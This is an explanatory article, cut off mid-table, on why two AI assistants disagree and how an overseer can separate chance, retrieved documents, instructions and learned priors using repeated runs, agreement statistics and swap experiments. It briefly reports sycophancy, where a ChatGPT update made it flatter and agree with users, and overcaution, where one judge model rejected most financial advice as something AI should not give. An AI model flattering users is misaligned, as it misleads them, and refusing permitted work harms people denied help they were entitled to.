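# Why Two AI Systems Disagree, and How to Decide Which to Trust

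## What can make two AI systems give different answers?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often answer the same question differently, even when they rank among the best available. Each is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of writing how text continues. The product adds instructions, a chat window and usually web search. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2026 study by the fact-checking company Lenz, gave five leading models 1,000 claims from Lenz's users, with web search switched on, and asked for one of five verdicts ranging from True to False. All five models gave a usable verdict on 997 claims, but they were unanimous on only 37% of those. On 34 claims, one model answered True while another answered False. The study had no answer key, so it can't show which models were wrong.

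Suppose a pharmacist asks two AI assistants whether the regulator has withdrawn a certain blood-pressure tablet. A says yes and B says no. Perhaps A's search found last week's withdrawal notice and B's search missed it. Perhaps B has a stored note that the pharmacist works in another country, where the tablet is still on sale. Or perhaps neither assistant searched, and B's training data ended before the withdrawal. The pharmacist is the overseer here, meaning the person or system that must decide what to do with the conflicting answers. In all three cases, the pharmacist sees the same yes and no. The assistants' stated confidence is little help, because the models in Lenz's study rated 76% of their answers 9 or 10 out of 10.

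### How an answer arises

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) gives a minimal account of how these models work, which is enough to show where most disagreements between them arise.

In training, a developer first adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text. Further training on example answers and human ratings then pushes it towards answers that people prefer. Lin stresses that this later stage alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so two models built from the same original model can behave quite differently. After training, ordinary conversations don't change the weights.

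When a user asks a question, the product assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives before it answers. The context includes the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and anything the product has stored about the user. Many products also search for documents and add passages from them to the context, a step called retrieval. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. A filter may then block or replace the answer before the user sees it.

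In short:

answer = f(weights, documents, other context, chance)

The f stands for everything the product does with these ingredients, including how it picks tokens and what its filters block. It also varies between products.

Chance can affect which token the software picks. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a 60% probability of being the first word about the tablet and "No" 40%, and the software draws at those odds. Two runs of this system will then conflict 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so each run will tend to justify whichever word came up. Developers can make the software always take the most likely token, which removes most of this variation.

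### Documents, other context and learned priors

A difference in documents means that the search step gave model A the withdrawal notice but gave model B an old price list or nothing.

Strictly speaking, documents are context too. Once the search step has put the notice in, the model receives it in the same stream of text as its instructions, and Lin files retrieved text and conversation history together under "contextual memory". The boundary between documents and other context is a practical one, and it depends on who or what supplied the text. (If the pharmacist pastes the notice into the chat, the model gets the same words that a search would have delivered. But nobody would repair the search engine because a pharmacist forgot to paste something.)

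Other context is everything in the context that the search step did not supply, including the developer's instructions, the conversation history, and stored memory about the user. It can reverse an answer on its own. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models 100 factual questions, each with a one-sentence document containing a wrong answer. When told to use only the document, the models gave its answer essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge, with the document still in view, they gave the document's answer between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. So two copies of one model with identical documents can contradict each other because their instructions differ.

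A learned prior is the set of remembered facts, habits of judgement and thresholds for verdicts that a model brings from training before it reads any context. It shows most plainly in closed-book answers, which the model gives without documents or search. *LLMpedia* (2026) had three models each write an encyclopedia from memory, starting from the same subject and following the links that each model proposed. Only 7.3% of subjects appeared in all three. The paper rules out random noise as the explanation, but the figure probably overstates how much the models' knowledge differs, because a few early links can lead each model to different subjects. The differences were also not mostly contradictions. Claims about the subjects that weren't shared by all three held up about as well as claims about those that were, wherever there was evidence to check them, so learned priors can differ as much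 in what they leave out as in what they get wrong.

These causes can also affect each other. In many products the model writes its own search queries, and the results go into its next prompt. If B missed the withdrawal notice because its model worded the query badly or didn't search, then the difference in documents came from what the model learned in training.

### Causes that resemble these

A system can answer the same request differently each time by chance. This run-to-run variation is the easiest cause of disagreement to overlook, because a user normally sees one answer from each system and assumes it would not change. Its importance varies by task. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had three models each grade the same outputs ten times. Scores from a single grader varied by a standard deviation of about 0.04 to 0.05, and scores from different graders by 0.10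 to 0.22. Most of the gap between those graders was therefore systematic, and a smaller part came from run-to-run variation.

Two AI systems can agree on the facts and still answer an ambiguous question differently. A question about whether a tablet has been withdrawn could refer to Britain or Canada, and to one strength or all of them. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, describes several chatbots that presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. When the right answer depends on the nation, two chatbots can give different answers that are each correct for a different nation. Programming requests can be ambiguous too. *Doc2CI* (Ghaleb, 2026) asked 16 models to write configuration files for software-testing services, with the software set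 to choose the most likely token each time. The models differed mainly in how broadly they interpreted the request. Some returned the expected fragment, and others returned a complete file.

Two systems can also have different thresholds for applying a label. Suppose the manufacturer has recalled two batches of the tablet. Both assistants may know this, yet one may label the claim "Mostly True" and the other "Mixed". In Lenz's study, Gemini 3.1 Pro used the three middle labels for 16% of claims and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research for 56%. This suggests different thresholds, but each model did its own searching, so some of the gap may come from the documents they found. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) offers a cleaner test. Ten models marked answers right or wrong, and each was given the question, the answer and the correct solution, so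 none had to search. Average accuracy was 96.5%, a somewhat inflated figure because the models' own near-unanimous verdict served as the truth for most items. But the models tended to make different kinds of mistakes. Switching models changed leniency, the share of a model's errors that pass a wrong answer rather than fail a right one, by up to 56.1 percentage points. More detailed instructions lowered it by 28.9 points, so a threshold is partly learned and partly a product of the context.

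*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) concludes that comparing two such graders at their default thresholds means comparing arbitrary points on two different curves. It proposes asking each grader for a graded score and applying the cut-off yourself.

Two AI systems can also differ because one refuses to answer a question that the other will answer. Simon, Fletcher and Nielsen (2024), in *How Generative AI Chatbots Responded to Questions and Fact-checks*, put 100 questions about that year's British election to three chatbots. ChatGPT-4o and Perplexity generally answered, while Gemini often declined. It can be hard to tell whether a refusal comes from the model's weights or from the software around it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, users noticed that it would not criticise China's ruling party. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes the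 refusals to the surrounding software and writes that they disappeared when people downloaded the weights and ran the model themselves. Lin places the censorship partly in that software and partly in the weights. Lin's account fits later events better, because independent groups retrained R1 or edited its weights to remove the refusals, which would have been unnecessary if leaving the official app had been enough.

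Finally, a system may not report what it "believes", which is shorthand here for the answer its training would otherwise support. (Lin recommends keeping such words for carefully specified functional roles.) This happened in Jeripity Venkata's experiments with planted documents. With no instruction about which source to prefer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the planted answer about 98% to 99% of the time, even on well-known facts. When told to rely on their own knowledge, they mostly stopped. A system may also change its answer to please the user. CSET recalls that in April 2025 a change in training made ChatGPT more sycophantic (more inclined to flatter and agree) and had to be undone. An assistant like that might answer "no" because the pharmacist seemed to hope for that answer.

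### Why the cause matters

If B lacked the withdrawal notice, the pharmacist can paste it in and ask again, which takes seconds. If B's answer came from a learned prior, pasting in the notice will probably still change the answer, since a single sentence can easily change a model's output, but only for that conversation. The next pharmacist who asks without the notice will get the old answer, because the weights haven't changed. A habit of judgement, such as a tendency to pass doubtful claims, is even harder to correct because no single document will fix it. A lasting fix requires changing the weights, as the groups that reworked R1 did.

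Giving a model a document can change its answer without making it correct, because models go along with false sentences about as readily as true ones. A document published on the web may also never reach the model. Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims before and after publishing its own articles on them, and multiple models gave misinformation both times.

Which system the pharmacist should trust depends partly on which of these situations applies. One way to find out is to run a swap experiment, in which one system gets the other's documents or instructions and everything else stays the same.

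### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of questions on which two systems give the same answer. It misleads when one answer is much more common than the rest. Suppose both assistants classify 100 medicines:

| | B: withdrawn | B: not withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| **A: withdrawn** | 4 | 6 |
| **A: not withdrawn** | 6 | 84 |

They agree on 88 of the 100, which sounds good. But each assistant labels only 10 medicines "withdrawn". Two systems that handed out labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the systems actually fill:

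κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. If each assistant had labelled half the medicines "withdrawn", chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76.

Krippendorff's alpha serves the same purpose but is calculated from disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. The assistants disagree on 12% of medicines, and two verdicts drawn at random from the pooled 200 would differ 18.1% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.12/0.181, or about 0.34. Its advantage is that it handles more than two systems and can count a near miss on an ordered scale as a small disagreement. Lenz's five models were unanimous on only a minority of claims, but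 they reached an alpha of 0.77 because their verdicts were only one step apart on a further 40%. Krippendorff, whom Lenz cites, recommends an alpha of at least 0.80 for relying on the data and allows tentative conclusions from 0.667.

Similar rates of raw agreement can give very different scores after correcting for chance. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models picked the same preferred response on 22 of 29 questions, or 76%, with a kappa of 0.51. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge whether AI-written advice in fields such as finance was safe. Their verdicts agreed 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04. Most of the models called nearly everything safe, while Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of it unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not be giving such advice at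 all.

A low kappa also needs careful interpretation. In *AdversaBench* (2026), two models that graded other models' answers agreed 87% of the time but had a kappa of −0.053. One failed about 97% of the answers and the other about 90%, so chance alone would have produced 87% agreement. So few answers passed that it was hard to tell whether the two models agreed for good reasons. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting both the raw rate and the corrected figure.

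Neither figure shows what caused the disagreement. Lenz gave all five models the same wording and instructions, but each model ran its own search and had its own weights and thresholds. These three differences could have contributed in almost any proportion to the alpha of 0.77.

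## How can an overseer separate the causes from chance and from one another?

The pharmacist has one yes from A and one no from B, which is not enough to show that the assistants differ. Two assistants that each answer yes 60% of the time will contradict each other as often as either contradicts itself. So before looking for a cause, the pharmacist should ask each assistant the same question several times, in a new conversation each time so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

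### Asking again

Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, did this on a large scale. They asked the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 200 questions that call for a list, such as a request for five robot vacuum cleaners that suit a flat with pets. They asked each question 50 times per engine from Germany and 50 times from the United States, which gave 60,000 responses. Although each set of 50 answers usually arrived within a few minutes, two answers from the same engine to the same question named a different first item 32% of the time.

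Anyone comparing two engines therefore has to subtract the disagreement that each engine has with itself. The study calls the remainder the engine penalty:

P = ½(AA + BB) − AB

AA is the average similarity between two of A's answers, BB is the same for B, and AB is the average similarity between an answer from A and an answer from B. A penalty of zero means that switching engines changes the answer no more than asking the same engine again. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues scored similarity from 0 to 1, giving most weight to the top of the list. Two answers from the same engine averaged .69, and two from different engines averaged .51, so the average penalty was .18. The penalty was more than twice as large for open-ended questions as for the most clear-cut ones.

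The formula also works for yes-or-no questions if matching answers score 1 and conflicting answers score 0. The penalty is then the square of the difference between the two systems' probabilities of saying yes. Suppose A says yes 60% of the time and B 40%. Their answers conflict in 52% of comparisons, but two answers from the same system conflict in 48%, so the penalty is only .04. If A says yes 90% of the time and B 20%, the penalty is .49.

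Skipping the subtraction can double the apparent effect of a cause. Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, kept a model and its instructions fixed and let its search tool draw on a larger collection of web pages. Across 400 questions, answers from before and after the expansion differed in meaning in 21.1% of comparisons. But answers from an unchanged collection already differed in 10.9%, so the new pages accounted for only about 10 points. (Accuracy fell by just 1.5 points, so anyone watching accuracy alone would have missed most of this.)

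The number of repeats needed depends on how close the most frequent answers are. In *Ask Again*, eight runs almost always identified an engine's most frequent first item when it led the runner-up by 40 percentage points or more. When the lead was 10 points or less, eight runs identified the leader about half the time, and 25 runs only 60% of the time. A yes-or-no question can need fewer runs. If A says yes five times out of five and B says no five times out of five, chance is a poor explanation, because two systems with the same probability of saying yes would split that cleanly at most once in 512 attempts. But five runs don't give a precise estimate of either system's probability, since five yeses in a row are still compatible with a system that says yes only 55% of the time.

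Some disagreements persist no matter how often an overseer repeats the question. Asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first in all 200 of their answers, while Perplexity gave the same three sports all 100 times, none of them Kambala. The engines really do differ on this question, but the penalty can't show whether they found different pages or learned different things.

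### Why temperature 0 doesn't remove chance

Identical requests often produce different answers even when developers set a model's temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 so that the software always takes the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He at Thinking Machines Lab, reports that a large Qwen model produced 80 different texts when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the texts diverged further after that.

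Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together in batches. When traffic changes the size of a batch, the software may add the numbers for each request in a different order, which alters the last digits of the token probabilities. This usually doesn't affect the output, but if two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one is more probable and therefore the rest of the text.

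Researchers have disagreed about why the order of addition changes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death*, also traced the variation to rounding, but they attributed the changing order to the timing of parallel computations on the graphics chip. Thinking Machines Lab rejects that account for the computations that produce an answer, because repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip gave results identical to the last bit. Either way, the variation can be large. When Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The competition has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers move the score a lot. Using 32-bit numbers, which carry more digits, removed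 the variation.

Some fixes are available to people who run a model themselves. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the relevant routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 Feynman texts came out identical, but a test workload took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) brought the method to a widely used open serving program. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that this method guarantees repeatability only on one type of chip, and proposes one that works across types. Users of ordinary services still can't rely on any of these fixes, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) describes the same dependence on batches in November 2026. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the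 software's random draws, doesn't help either, because according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a seed controls the sampling but not the rounding.

Even perfect repeatability would not show the pharmacist how firm an answer is. At temperature 0, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 51% would say yes every time, just like a model that gives it 99%. Repeated runs at the normal temperature are the better test because they reveal how close the model was to saying no.

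### Why published averages are no substitute

Studies that have measured how much of the variation comes from chance, wording and choice of model get very different figures. An overseer therefore has no typical shares to look up, which makes testing harder.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 runs of each. The model accounted for 41% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, the prompt for 36% and chance for 11%. The other 12% was an interaction, as some prompts helped some models more than others. For the number of ideas in the same answers, the model accounted for 51% of the variance, the prompt for only 4% and chance for 34%. So the shares depend heavily on which feature of an answer one measures.

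How much each cause contributes also depends on the task. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered test questions without changing the right answer, for example by adding typos or stray spaces. These changes accounted for up to half of the variance in whether a given model answered correctly. The study ran each version only once, so that figure includes run-to-run variation, and the paper treats it as an upper bound. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three models judged the safety of 141 AI answers. There, the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of judge accounted for 43.8%.

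Chance also came out below 0.5% in Messing's study, but that figure describes the error in an average over all 141 answers, where random flips mostly cancel out. Messing notes that chance is a large component for individual answers, so the figure would mislead the pharmacist, who has only one question. An overseer should therefore measure the case at hand and include two or three rewordings among the repeats. If A says yes to "Has the regulator withdrawn this tablet?" and no to "Is this tablet still on sale?", its answers are consistent. If it says yes to both, its disagreement with the other system comes partly from its own inconsistency.

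### The swap experiment

Once repeated runs have shown that A and B differ, the overseer can look for the reason with a swap experiment. Suppose the pharmacist has saved the documents each assistant found. Two models and two sets of documents make four combinations. The pharmacist turns off web search, keeps the question and instructions the same, runs each combination several times and records how often the answer is yes.

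Here is an invented example, in which A's search found the withdrawal notice and B's missed it. The figures are probabilities of "yes":

| | A's documents | B's documents |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | .9 | .3 |
| **Model B** | .8 | .2 |

The original disagreement is a gap of .7 between model A with A's documents (.9) and model B with B's documents (.2). Replacing A's documents with B's lowers the probability by .6 with either model, from .9 to .3 for A and from .8 to .2 for B. Replacing model A with model B lowers the probability by .1 with either set of documents. The documents therefore account for .6 of the gap and the model for .1. If the pharmacist gives B the notice, most of the disagreement will go away.

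The next example is also invented. This time the notice identifies the tablet only by its licence number, and only model A connects that number with the brand name:

| | A's documents | B's documents |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | .9 | .2 |
| **Model B** | .2 | .2 |

The gap is again .7, but now the order of swapping matters. If the pharmacist starts with model A and A's documents and swaps the documents first, the probability drops from .9 to .2. Swapping the model afterwards changes nothing, so the documents seem to explain the whole gap. If the pharmacist swaps the model first, the model seems to explain it instead. Neither order is more correct, so the usual solution is to average the two results, which gives each cause (.7 + 0) / 2 = .35. Game theorists call this share the Shapley value, a contributor's effect averaged over every order in which the contributors could be added.

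B needs both the notice and model A to close the gap. Giving B only the notice would achieve nothing, because model B can't interpret it, and putting model A in B's place would achieve nothing without the notice. A would lose its answer if it lost either one. The two figures of .35 therefore don't mean that fixing one cause would close half the gap. An overseer can see this in the four original figures but not in the averages, and so should keep the table.

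An overseer can check whether the causes depend on each other by adding the two figures on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, then subtracting the other two. The result is 0 for the missed notice (.9 + .2 − .3 − .8), so the effects add up. For the licence number it is .7 (.9 + .2 − .2 − .2), which is the whole gap.

Such dependence can be strong in real systems. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested teams in which one model plans a task and another carries it out. On software repairs, a team with GPT-5.4 planning and MiniMax-M2.7 executing scored 44 points above the level that the two single-model teams would reach for the same money. With the roles reversed, the pair scored 8 points below that level.

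Each cell of the table is an estimate. With ten runs per cell, the margin of error on the documents' effect in the missed-notice example is about ±.25 (at 95% confidence), so an effect of .6 is clearly above zero. The model's effect of .1 has the same margin and could easily be zero. Narrowing the margin to ±.1 would take about 60 runs per cell. For most decisions the extra runs would be wasted, since the pharmacist needs to find the main cause and can usually ignore a small one.

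### Deciding what to swap

A swap credits a cause with everything that moves along with it. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, let one model begin a series of tasks and another finish it using the first model's history. They measured how far the newcomer moved towards its predecessor:

share = (Y with X's history − Y with its own) / (X with its own − Y with its own)

A share of 0 means that the history made no difference to model Y, and 1 means that Y matched X. In the licence-number example, the same formula gives 0 when B receives A's documents and 1 when A receives B's, so it distinguishes the two directions. On online shopping tasks, a small Qwen model scored nearly 50 percentage points below a larger one and gained about 35 points when it inherited the larger model's history, a share of roughly .7. The history contained useful facts, such as earlier purchases,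 but the small model also picked up habits from it, such as writing more detailed search queries. Summarising the histories before passing them on reduced this copying. An overseer who swaps whole transcripts and sees the answer change can't tell whether the facts or the habits caused the change.

Search raises a similar problem, because swapping the documents is different from swapping the search tool. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, gave a range of models the same 830 hard questions and the same collection of about 100,000 documents, and changed the tool that searched it. Four of their accuracy figures make a real two-by-two table:

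| | Keyword search | Neural search |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| **GPT-5** | 55.9% | 70.1% |

The gap between the worst and best combinations is 55.5 points. Averaging over the two orders in which the search tool and model can be changed attributes 17.5 points to the search tool and 38 to the model. But GPT-5 ran more than twice as many searches as GPT-4.1, and with keyword search it found 62% of the relevant documents against GPT-4.1's 16%. Much of the "model" effect may therefore have come from GPT-5 finding better documents. If the researchers had saved the documents each model found and given them to the other model, that part would have counted as an effect of the documents.

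Both versions are legitimate, but they answer different questions. Someone deciding which component of a product to replace should swap the search tool. The pharmacist wants to know whether B would change its answer after reading what A read, which requires keeping the documents fixed.

Pasting documents into a chat can itself change an answer, since the model receives them in a different format and without its usual search instructions. *PROMPT* (2026), a protocol for testing the prompts of medical AI systems, addresses a similar problem with a placebo, a prompt that has the same structure as the real one but lacks the element being tested. It also starts every run with no conversation history, randomises the order of the runs and hides from the scorer which prompt produced which answer. For a document swap, the natural control is to paste A's own documents into a chat with A. If A said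 yes 90% of the time on its own website but only 60% of the time in this control, pasting has changed its answers, and the overseer should resolve that before interpreting the other cells.

### Three factors and eight cells

The two assistants may also have different instructions. With three factors (model, documents and instructions), each of which can come from A or B, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells and six possible orders of swapping. The documents come first in two of those orders, last in two, after only the model in one, and after only the instructions in one. Their share of the gap is therefore a weighted average of four effects:

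- ⅓ × the effect of swapping documents while the model and instructions are still A's
- ⅙ × the effect once the model is B's
- ⅙ × the effect once the instructions are B's
- ⅓ × the effect once both are B's

The same weights apply to the other two factors, and the three shares always add up to the full gap. Researchers already run experiments like this on AI agents. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) tested all eight combinations of three tools in an agent that translates mathematics into computer-checkable form. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components and found that a planning component had a negative share, meaning that adding it lowered accuracy on average. A disagreement can also include a negative share, which would mean that one difference was partly masking another. For example, B's instructions might push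 it towards yes, so the assistants would disagree even more if both had A's instructions.

An overseer can often run only five of the eight cells, the two original systems and the three single swaps from A. If the drops from the three single swaps add up to roughly the whole gap, the factors probably act independently, although it is possible, but unlikely, that interactions cancelled each other out. If the total is much larger or smaller than the gap, the other three cells are worth running. They would have been worth running in the licence-number example, where the drops from the single swaps add up to 1.4 for a gap of .7.

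### What access each test needs

The pharmacist can do much of this testing on a public website. Other tests need an API (an interface that lets programs send requests to a model), the provider's logs, or the model's weights.

| Access | What the overseer can do | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Public website** | Repeat and reword the question, paste in documents | Standing instructions, temperature, much of what the search found |
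| **API** | Set the instructions, supply fixed documents, automate many runs | The website's own instructions and filters |
| **Logs** | See the exact queries, passages and instructions behind the original answer | What the model would have said with different ones |
| **Weights** | Control every setting, make runs repeatable, read token probabilities directly | The software around the model in the finished product |

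Closed products can prevent an overseer from finishing the diagnosis. In *Ask Again*, none of the three websites revealed its temperature, Gemini did not report its search queries, and Perplexity did not mark which of the displayed sources it had cited. ChatGPT answers that shared both a search query and a set of cited sites still gave different lists, with an average similarity of .82, against .77 when only the query matched. Most of the variation therefore remained even with the visible search held constant. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues couldn't tell whether it came from passages they couldn't see, from the writing of the answer, or from the provider sending requests to different versions of its system. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) studied how the language of a question affects the products that an AI search service recommends. The service returned no citations,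 so the study could not rule out that language acted only through the search results.

A method from *Navigating the Shift* (2026) partly gets around this problem. Researchers asked a search-enabled version of GPT-4o to return word-for-word excerpts from the pages it found, with their addresses, then gave those excerpts to ordinary GPT-4o as fixed evidence. An overseer can collect documents for a swap in the same way, but should open the addresses and check the excerpts, since the model may omit something it relied on or copy it inaccurately. Results from an API also may not carry over to the website, where the instructions and search can be different.

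### Which tests to run first

The quickest test is to make the question precise by adding the country, the strength of the tablet and today's date. This takes a minute and may end the disagreement. The pharmacist can then ask each assistant about five times, in a new conversation each time, rewording the question in some of them. If either assistant gives mixed answers, it has no settled answer, and there may be no stable disagreement to explain.

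If the split persists, the pharmacist can use a public website to paste A's documents into B and B's documents into A. If B changes to yes when given the notice, the notice was enough to change its answer. If A still answers yes with only B's documents, it did so without the notice, and its answer probably came from training data about the withdrawal or from something else in its context. The next step is a full two-by-two experiment through an API, followed by adding instructions as a third factor. Requests for logs and work on the weights come last because they depend on the provider's cooperation or on specialist skill.

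For overseers who repeatedly face the same kind of disagreement, Messing recommends a small pilot that varies every plausible factor, then heavier testing of the factors that turn out to matter. In the safety study, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design cost 120 times as much and cut it by only another 5%. A single question rarely justifies even the smaller design. If B answers yes five times out of five with the notice, A answers no without it, and the notice is on the regulator's own website, the pharmacist can take the tablet off the shelf without further testing.

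## Did the systems find different documents, and did that change the answer?

Missing documents can explain a disagreement only if the two assistants found different documents. Two AI search services usually do, even when the same company runs both.

The common measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of pages that both systems cite divided by the number that at least one of them cites. If A cites five pages about the tablet, B cites four, and only the regulator's notice is on both lists, there are eight different pages in all and the index is 1/8, or 0.125. Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. The index can look low even when the lists share several pages. For example, two lists of ten pages with three in common score only 3/17, or about 0.18.

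### How far the sources overlap

For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Smith and colleagues sent 11,500 queries to three Google products in December 2025: ordinary Google Search, the AI Overviews that appear above its results, and the Gemini 2.5 Flash model with search switched on. All three returned sources for 7,439 queries. The average Jaccard index was 0.18 between AI Overviews and the ordinary results, 0.16 between Gemini and the ordinary results, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini. Since each product returned about nine sources, an index of 0.11 means the two AI products typically shared about two pages.

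Grossman and colleagues sent a sample of 100 queries to each product twice to measure how much its sources change between runs. The overlap between the two runs was 0.78 for ordinary search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. The two AI products overlap with themselves by an average of 0.56, but with each other by only 0.11. Variation between runs therefore explains some of the difference in their sources, but a gap of about 0.45 remains.

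Other audits found a difference in the same direction but of a different size. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, compared the pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity cited for 15 commercial questions on one day in June 2026. The average index was 0.008, and 85% of the comparisons had no page in common. The same engine's citations on consecutive days overlapped by 0.33. But the sample is tiny, and all the questions were about software for tracking how AI search engines cite companies, which is the field Tannenbaum's employer works in. The day-to-day figure is more typical of other studies. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.34 to 0.42 between consecutive days, and *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) found that repeated runs shared about 0.30 of their websites for Gemini and 0.50 for Perplexity. An overseer who compares Monday's sources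 from A with Tuesday's from B should therefore expect a low overlap even if A and B are the same product.

The differences remain large when we count websites instead of pages. *Navigating the Shift* compared the websites that AI systems cited with those in Google's top ten for 1,000 ranking requests, such as a request for the most reliable smartphones. The average overlap ranged from 4% for GPT-4o to 15% for Perplexity. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared the 100 websites that each system cited most across 11,000 queries. GPT-4o-mini with search shared about a quarter of its top 100 with Google's products. Encyclopedias and reference works made up 27% of its citations, compared with about 10% for ordinary Google Search. Social media made up almost none of its citations, compared with about 13% for Google Search.

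Pooling can hide differences, however. AI Overviews and ordinary Google results shared 68% of their top 100 websites in that study, yet Grossman and colleagues found an overlap of only 0.18 when they compared pages query by query. Two assistants can rely on the same websites in general and still have read different pages about the tablet. (All these audits count the sources that a system listed, and whether an answer actually depended on them is a separate question.)

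### Do different sources change the answer?

Different sources can lead to the same answer, because many pages may report the same withdrawal. For *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues ran 4,706 queries on Google Search and five AI search systems, then repeated them about two months later. The two runs of AI Overviews had only 18% of their pages in common, but the range of topics in the answers stayed largely stable. This is a loose test of whether the answers agreed, because an answer that reports a withdrawal and one that denies it cover the same topic.

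Grossman and colleagues made small edits to 200 queries, such as changing "United States" to "U.S.", and found that the more an AI Overview's sources changed, the more its wording changed (a correlation of 0.62). The edits themselves could have affected both the sources and the wording, and two answers can share few words and still give the same verdict.

Controlled experiments give better evidence. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, gave one GPT-5.4 agent 100 hard questions and changed only the search service, using Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl in turn. The agent got 25, 25 and 26 questions right, but often on different questions. It got only 10 right with all three services, and 44 right with at least one. Switching from one service to another changed whether the answer was right on about 23 questions in 100, averaged over the three pairs of services. Selvam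 and Ghosh ran each question only once with each service, so that figure includes run-to-run variation.

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) changed the collection of documents instead. A small Qwen model checked 293 claims against a few passages that human annotators had selected, and then against full collections, including about 20 million passages from Wikipedia. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, depending on the set of claims. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop. When the researchers repeated identical requests, 20 verdicts changed, but the changes nearly cancelled out and accuracy moved by only about a point. The experiment shows that documents can have a large effect, but it probably overstates the effect between two real assistants, because neither starts with a hand-picked collection.

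The effect may also depend on how much the model learned about the subject in training. In *Navigating the Shift*, researchers gave GPT-4o search excerpts, asked it for a ranking, and then swapped the names of two products or firms throughout the excerpts. This moved entries by an average of 2.6 places for well-known names and 4.6 for obscure ones. But shuffling the order of the excerpts moved them by 2.3 and 4.2 places. Most of the movement was therefore instability, and the test is weak evidence that GPT-4o followed the content of the excerpts.

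### What the Lenz studies can show

In May 2026 Lenz gave 1,000 of its users' claims to five systems. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro answered without search, while a second copy of Gemini 3 Pro and Perplexity's Sonar Pro could search. The two copies of Gemini gave the same verdict on 75% of claims, while the three models without search agreed with one another on 53% to 65%. This suggests that changing the model matters more than adding search.

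The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. Gemini called 94% of claims either True or False without search, and 87% with it, so its two copies would often match by chance. Cohen's kappa, calculated from Lenz's rounded percentages, corrects for this:

| Pair | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro with and without search** | 75% | 0.57 |
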